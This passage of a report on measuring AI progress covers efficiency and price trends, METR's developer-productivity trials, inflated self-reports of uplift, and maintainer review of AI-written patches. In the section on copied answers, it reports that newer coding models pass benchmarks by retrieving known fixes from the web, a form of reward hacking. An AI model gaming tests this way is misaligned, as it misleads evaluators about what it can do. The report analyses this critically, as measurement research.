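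The three-month figure is less certain than its interval might suggest, because it covers less than a year and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between problems. The problems also have fast, clear scores, which real research often lacks. In versions of four problems that hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier and Opus 4.5 kept 40%. These similar drops give no sign that messier problems would change the doubling time, but two models on four problems are weak evidence.

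The models also didn't achieve their results by inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and it classified none as having a component new to the literature. The better submissions mostly combined known techniques. Most of the experts' submissions did the same, so the lack of new methods may reflect the problems, or the 40-hour limit, as much as the models.

### The same performance with fewer resources

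TasteVal's multiplier measures efficiency at research. The best-known claim about the efficiency of the models themselves is the "densing law", which concerns their size. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and more of them require more memory and computation. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

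A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves relating size to benchmark scores.

They applied this to 29 open models released since February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In one of their examples, a model matched one released four months earlier while using only 35% as many parameters.

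One weakness, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers may have trained some models too closely on well-known benchmarks. The law also appears not to hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests how many facts 100 open models know. If density had doubled every three and a half months, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than two, which was indistinguishable from no change. The paper says this falsifies the densing law, but that goes too far, because the paper also accepts that density has risen on reasoning benchmarks. A better reading is that newer small models reason like older large ones but know fewer facts.

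A second set of estimates covers the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The eight-month halving time that Marcus found behind Mollick's claim is one of these estimates. Epoch AI based it on 231 models and measured performance by how well the models predicted text. The models grew larger while methods improved, so separating the two effects depends heavily on the statistical analysis.

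Newer estimates are mostly faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, cites a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, or a halving time of about six months. Aigazine, a news site, gives estimates from 2025 of threefold to tenfold a year, or halving times of 7.6 to 3.6 months.

Prices have fallen faster. Epoch AI tracked the cost of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks over three years and found that it fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, halving every 1.2 to 3.8 months. The price of GPT-4's performance on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls were recent, so Epoch AI doubted they would last. The rate also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of solving maths problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark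 and 3.2-fold on another.

Prices also depend on profit margins. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds much smaller price falls among models with open licences, which anyone can host, and suggests that cheap open models push down the prices of other models. *The Price of Progress* therefore looks only at open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware, finding an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. This is close to Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for training, but it measures the cost of running a model, so neither figure confirms the other.

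Customers who always buy the best model may not see prices fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked prices by market tier instead of by fixed performance. Prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices showed almost no exponential decline, partly because models that reason at length cost far more.

### Why an efficiency doubling does not double ability

| What doubles or halves | Source | Data | Time | Main weakness |
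|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length in science, maths and programming (50% success) | METR | Public scores up to 2025 | 2–6 months | Many human times are guesses |
| Driving time without a takeover (Tesla) | METR | Owners' reports | about 20 months | One company's product |
| Task length in hacking (80% success) | AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | Token limit, few long tasks |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments | Jaffe and Sherburn | Since December 2025 | 3.0 months | Eight problems, short period |
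| Final score on the same problems | Jaffe and Sherburn | 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | Eight problems |
| Parameters for a fixed score | Xiao and colleagues | 2023 to 2024 | 3.3 months | Does not hold for facts |
| Training computation for a fixed score | Epoch AI | 231 models, up to 2023 | 8 months | Models grew at the same time |
| Price of a fixed score | Epoch AI | Three years of prices | 1.2–3.8 months | Varies with the score chosen |

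These are different trends, even where the numbers in the fourth column are similar. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* presents METR's 89-day doubling time as independent confirmation of the densing law. It also wrongly describes METR's result as a doubling of the time a model needs for a fixed task, which would mean models were getting slower.

With an efficiency trend, the cost of matching the best model can halve even if that model doesn't change. Relatedly, Xiao and colleagues note that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the best open models of 2024 but did not have the highest density.

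AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The two did about equally well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, but V4-Pro got less far in a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop, or about five and a half halvings. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time implies that the longest tasks the best models could manage only about doubled in length over those five months.

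Lower costs can still increase ability if people spend the savings on more computation. In AISI's comparison of token limits, 20 times as many tokens made the best horizon about seven times as long. At that rate, halving the price of a token would let a user with a fixed budget attempt hacking tasks about 1.6 times as long.

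## Developers' estimates of their own speed compared with measured speed

The doubling times in the earlier sections describe what models can do or what they cost, not whether people work faster with them. METR tested that in a randomized trial of programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

### The 2025 trial

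For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were on average ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

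Each developer listed real tasks on the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the draw came last, developers couldn't save the easy tasks for AI, and using AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier workplace studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise just because AI writes longer code or people submit their work in smaller pieces.

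On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave them basic training in Cursor. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI barred.

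METR defined the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI barred) − 1

so −50% means that AI halves the time and +100% means that it doubles it. To estimate S, Becker and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for difficulty, based on the developers' own forecasts. The adjustment made a difference, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. A plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

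| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 min |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 min |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 119 min |

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. A developer who has just finished a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and time may seem to pass faster when the work is easier.

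### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote.

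METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked information that the developers had never written down.

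METR found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or unclear. For example, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have been doing more than the task required. But developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others. METR warns against relying on any one of these comparisons, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves little data in each.

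Sixteen developers is also a small sample for the main result. The interval barely excludes zero, so AI might have made almost no difference to their speed. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger. Even the lower end of the interval, a 2% increase in time taken, is 22 percentage points away from the 20% saving they estimated.

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that the trial was not blinded, because there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Developers knew when they were using AI, and METR relied on the times they reported. But the developers expected AI to speed them up, so any bias in their reports would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

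A more common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor, which only 44% had used before. METR found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But these subgroups are small, and the data can't show what happens after several hundred hours.

The choice of projects limits the result more seriously. METR says the result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Two earlier experiments on artificial tasks found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. The 56% speed-up was for writing a very basic web server, which is easy for a model because its training data probably contain many similar programs.

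The length of the tasks also helps reconcile the slowdown with METR's time-horizon curve. The tasks took an average of two hours for people who knew the code. In METR's earlier comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a two-hour task in the trial might count as 10 to 36 hours on the time-horizon scale. METR's logistic curve implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of about one hour, would complete a 10-hour task by itself about 9% of the time. The contractor ratio is rough, and developers in the trial used AI for parts of tasks as well as whole ones. Still, a model with a one-hour horizon had little chance of doing most of this work by itself.

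### The follow-up and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. AI reduced task times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

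METR drew the new recruits from a wider range of projects, including some small, new ones. If large, familiar projects were the main cause of the 2025 slowdown, these recruits should have gained more speed from AI than the returning developers, but they appear to have gained less. However, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and METR doesn't trust either estimate because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

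This reluctance biased the trial in two ways. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so METR lost the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's (2026) surveys that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

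Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. If the developer submits all ten to METR's study, AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.1, a saving of about 30%. If the developer holds back the three tasks where AI helps most, METR measures a saving of 10%.

METR found other problems that it considered less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a given task had taken.

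METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is poor evidence of a speed-up by itself, since those in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it wasn't. The measured times are better evidence, because the estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up even though the selection of tasks biased it towards a slowdown. The size of the change is much less certain, partly because the 19% slowdown is an average over all 16 original developers, including the six who didn't return.

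METR now plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which it sets the tasks. As of May 2026, it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both asked people how much AI helped them and measured it on the same scale. That trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but the error it found can't simply be subtracted from other people's estimates, because its developers used older tools on projects poorly suited to AI.

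### What workers report

In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in speed, compared with 1.4 to 2 times in value. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

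Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people, who said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their work to Claude. A later Anthropic system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, gave a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people reported very large gains.

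By March 2026, the median estimate in Anthropic's employee survey was a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey and hadn't made clear what the figure meant. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its overall pace of progress was well short of doubling.

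In May 2026 METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but METR thought it provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other evidence. In the report on its own survey, METR advised AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers.

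The highest estimates come from informal Slack polls at Anthropic in October 2026. Staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

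Going from 4 times in March to 12 times in October would be a doubling time of about four and a half months, similar to the doubling times for capabilities. But the first figure is a median and the second an average, and the October poll covered people who were using the most capable model. More importantly, both figures are people's beliefs about their own speed, and METR's trial showed that developers can believe AI makes them faster when it makes them slower.

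Anthropic didn't treat the polls as a measure of its own progress. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and later estimated 1.9 from Anthropic's benchmark index.

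### Why a project speeds up less than its parts

Exaggeration isn't the only possible reason for the gap between 12 times and 2. Even if people measured their own speed perfectly, a whole project would speed up by less than the tasks they use AI for. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten days and AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster. Those six days shrink to 0.6, but the other four days remain, so the project takes 4.6 days and is about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take four days, so it could never be more than 2.5 times faster.

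By the same formula, a twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work would double overall speed. For a person's entire job to go 12 times faster, however, AI would have to speed up at least 92% of it, because the remaining work can take no more than a twelfth of the original time. Meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments to finish would easily take more than that in most research jobs.

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In Anthropic's August 2025 study, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that staff would not otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. A programmer might spend four hours on essential work without AI and another four using it to build four small tools, each of which would have taken ten hours by hand. The day's output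 would have taken 44 hours without AI, so the programmer could honestly report being 5.5 times as fast. But if each tool is worth only as much as an hour of essential work, the day produced no more value than eight hours of essential work without AI.

Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers were each producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) tried to work out how large the true gain might be, using a standard economic model in which people can partly replace one kind of work with another:

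U = M^β

Here M and U are the factors by which a researcher's code and total output increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. A strict bottleneck would have limited U to 2, but then the amount of useful code could also only have doubled. Since researchers wrote 8 times as much, either much of the extra code isn't very useful, or it is replacing some of their other work, for instance by letting them run more experiments instead of deliberating over which to run.

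Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, as it seems to have done in the 2025 trial, and people may build things they don't need because building them has become fun. After allowing for these effects, his central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. He also left out any help that AI gives with work other than coding, and including it would raise the estimate.

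Research at an AI company needs computing power as well as people's time, and faster researchers still share the same chips. Kwa cites a rough formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research grows with researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. By that formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up research by about 1.8 times. An eightfold increase in code could therefore accompany progress that is less than twice as fast.

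### Uplift and time horizons

Uplift can also grow much more slowly than capability. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If both estimates were right, the multiplier grew about 1.5-fold in a year. METR's 131-day doubling time implies that the length of software tasks models could complete grew almost sevenfold in the same time. Respondents expected the multiplier to reach only 2.5 by March 2027.

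Amdahl's law suggests one reason. In the ten-day project, AI makes 60% of the work 10 times faster. Doubling that to 20 times would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2 times to 2.3. Keeping it at 10 times but extending AI's help to 80% of the work would raise the overall speed-up to 3.6 times. Longer time horizons can therefore increase uplift a good deal when they let people give AI work they previously had to do themselves, but very little when AI only gets faster at work it was already doing.

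## AI-written code that passes tests and is rejected by reviewers

Programmers can also disagree with a model's benchmark score because they judge the same work by different criteria. Most coding benchmarks use algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs a set of tests and counts the work as a success if it passes. Before the maintainers of a software project merge a pull request (a proposed change) into the shared code, they check whether it works, whether others can read it, and whether it includes tests and documentation. METR calls this holistic scoring. METR's time horizons are based on algorithmic scoring, so a stricter standard could change them.

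### One agent under two kinds of scoring

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares the two kinds of scoring on 18 tasks from its trial of experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR gave the tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked alone, then ran its code against the tests the human developers had written for the same changes. The agent couldn't see these tests.

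The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. That is close to the rate expected for tasks of this length, given the model's one-hour time horizon. METR's researchers then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand. They judged none of the 15 fit to merge without changes.

| Fault | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
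|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made of several characters. Its version passed all 26 tests, but it was long-winded, repeated checks that weren't needed and didn't use a function the library already had for counting such characters. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

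METR estimated that the submissions would take 42 minutes to repair on average, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The original developers took 78 minutes per task. The repair estimates exclude the time a developer spends prompting the agent, waiting for it and finding out what is wrong, and METR's reviewers had the finished human version to compare with. The shorter repair times therefore don't necessarily conflict with the trial, in which developers were slower with AI.

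METR first showed the results in a bar chart that gave the mergeable share a confidence interval of 0 to 0, which implied that the agent could never produce mergeable work. On 13 August it replaced the chart with a flow diagram and acknowledged that the interval was wrong. A standard exact calculation for 15 failures in 15 attempts gives 0 to 22%. For the four submissions that passed the tests, it gives 0 to 60%, so this study alone can't show that reviewers would reject most code that passes.

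### Maintainers review 296 patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) reports a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in nearly every submission in the earlier study.

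As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences between reviewers more than bad code. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be large, at about 17 to 30 points.

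Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem, so the rejections were not just a matter of taste. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. They accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

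The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. The human patches in the control were versions the projects had accepted. METR therefore doesn't claim the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems. The single-attempt condition is missing from the headline of The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

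Agents' work can fare much better in live projects. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written pull requests it studied, which reorganised code without changing what it does. People may have submitted only the agents' promising work or revised it first, so this rate isn't comparable with METR's. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, so some developers either missed these problems or didn't mind them.

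Standards also differ between projects. In a LessWrong discussion of METR's study, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one programmer expected reviewers on a huge professional project to reject most of his AI-written pull requests. He merges everything automatically on his own one-person project and deals with problems later, so the test score may be the better guide for him.

### Level and slope

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

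| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The maintainers' horizons are much shorter, but that doesn't by itself mean that they grow more slowly. Suppose a model with a test horizon h passes the tests on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. If reviewers accept a share a of the passing work at every task length, the model's overall success rate is a · h/(h + t). Setting this to one half gives the horizon under review:

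t = h · (2a − 1)

If *a* stays the same, review shortens every horizon by the same factor, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope. If *a* changes over time, the slope changes too. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Share of passing work accepted | Horizon at start | Horizon after a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | – | 60 min | 240 min | 6 months |
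| Review, constant share | 75% throughout | 30 min | 120 min | 6 months |
| Review, falling share | 75%, then 62.5% | 30 min | 60 min | 12 months |
| Review, rising share | 75%, then 100% | 30 min | 240 min | 4 months |

Under the formula, rejecting half of the passing work can shorten a horizon by much more than half. When a is 50%, the horizon is zero, because reviewers accept only half of the model's work even on tasks where it always passes the tests.

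METR's data clearly show that merge rates are lower than test scores, but they don't establish that the two are rising at different rates. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR considers weak evidence of a difference. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster than test scores.

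Merge rates would rise more slowly than test scores even if reviewers rejected the same share of passing patches from every model. If they always rejected half, for example, the merge rate would rise by half as many points as the test score. Judging by the number of patches that passed, test scores rose by roughly 28 points a year, and adjusted merge rates averaged a little under three fifths of test scores. If that fraction had been the same for every model, merge rates would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than test scores, which is slightly more than the difference METR measured.

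The time horizons suggest a widening gap, but the estimates are very noisy. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled about every four months when judged by automatic tests and about every eight months when judged by maintainers. If the series had ended with GPT-5, released less than two months before Sonnet 4.5, the maintainers' horizon would not have grown. METR's 95% interval for the difference ranges from a doubling time 158 months longer under maintainer review than under automatic tests to one 2 months shorter. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate beyond them to estimate the horizons. The data fit a lower curve for maintainers' decisions with about the same slope as the curve for automatic tests, though slower growth remains possible.

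Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the blog post behind the LessWrong discussion, argues that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares possible trend lines by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. A flat line predicted best, with a squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a line with one step up and 0.0129 for a steady rise.

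With only five models, this method favours the simplest line. The flat line even beat the line with a step, although METR saw a large increase in accepted patches between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the method could easily miss a smaller increase. Commenters on LessWrong also objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and ends before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, when many programmers noticed a jump in quality.

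### Newer models under stricter rules

Maintainers' reviews are slow and expensive, so the software company Cognition has tried to turn their standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote the grading criteria for 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Tests and language models apply the criteria, so maintainers don't have to read each patch.

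One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. This is a blocker, so the patch gets no credit, even though it would pass an ordinary test of the output.

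Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%, so even recent models often fall short of what maintainers want. Some models' scores fell much more than others' between version 1.1 and the new version. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

This suggests that stricter standards don't always lower scores by the same proportion. If newer models are better at meeting unstated requirements, as Opus 5.5 is compared with Kimi K3, their scores under strict rules could rise faster than their scores on ordinary tests. The evidence is indirect, because Cognition changed the tasks along with the criteria and compared models at one point in time rather than over several years.

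### Copied answers and broken tests

Cheating can make test scores rise faster than ability, because newer models are sometimes better at cheating. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that people have already fixed, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's June 2026 study for the code-editor company Cursor, tested models with and without access to the web and the project's later history.

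On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% under the usual conditions, where it could look up the answer, and 76.1% when it could not. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% and 82.0% respectively. The newer model's odds of success were therefore 3.2 times the older model's under the usual conditions, but only 1.4 times when neither could look up the answer. OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps, so the size of the distortion in a trend depends on which models it includes.

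On another version, SWE-bench Pro, Jain found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When it had no access to the known fixes, its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks by itself. Counting every copied answer as a failure would understate its ability.

SWE-bench Pro has faulty tests as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that aren't in the instructions, so correct work fails, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The best models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the final score must come from broken ones.

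These problems are less likely to distort METR's time horizons. METR uses keywords and language models to search its runs for cheating. Several people then check the suspicious runs and correct the scores before METR fits the curves.

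## Task success in daily research work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was the first AI company to publish detailed success rates from logs of its own staff's work with AI agents. It published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a follow-up with the same title on 18 November. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help doubled from 23% to 46%, though agents still failed or needed help on more than half of these tasks.

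### How OpenAI judged success

In ordinary work, nobody times a person doing the same task for comparison, and researchers rarely record whether an agent succeeded. OpenAI therefore used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels other agents' sessions, to sort the tasks into bands by how long a human would probably need and to count the successes in each band.

The September charts leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out unclear outcomes can change the success rate a lot. For example, if 35 of 100 sessions succeed, 41 fail and 24 are unclear, the published rate would be 46% (35 out of 76), but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. Outcomes are also easiest to determine for well-defined work, such as code that either runs or doesn't, so the tasks that remain may be better defined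 than researchers' work as a whole.

In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. If agents needed help in half of their successes in March too, their 13% unaided success rate on these longer tasks would correspond to about 26% when successes with help are included. This estimate is rough because OpenAI updated its method between the two reports (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

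Researchers may step in even when an agent isn't failing, because they have changed their minds or can see a quicker way. Unaided success may therefore understate what agents could do if people left them alone, as METR does in its tests.

### Which tasks agents completed

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
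| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied at least as much with the kind of task as with its length. The next table covers 1 August to 18 October. Two of the table's figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news story about the November report.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
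| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running trained models) and serving them to users | 25% |

Part of this spread may come from length, if monitoring tasks are usually shorter than coding tasks. But human time may also be a poor measure of how hard monitoring is. Watching a training run can take a person hours but require only a few decisions, much like answering METR's questions about long videos. Mistakes matter more when launching a run, because a wrong setting can waste a lot of computing time. Witkin points out that METR lists this as a difference between its tasks and real ones, since few of its tasks penalize a single mistake or involve using a scarce resource efficiently.

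OpenAI also has evidence for the high success rate on technical questions that doesn't depend on the classifier. It found that researchers were posting less often in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and as far as it knew, they hadn't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

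The results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, in the September report, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Both can be true, because the definition allows for human intervention and doesn't specify a success rate. But the agents fell short of what a manager might expect of an intern, which is to finish most one-day tasks alone.

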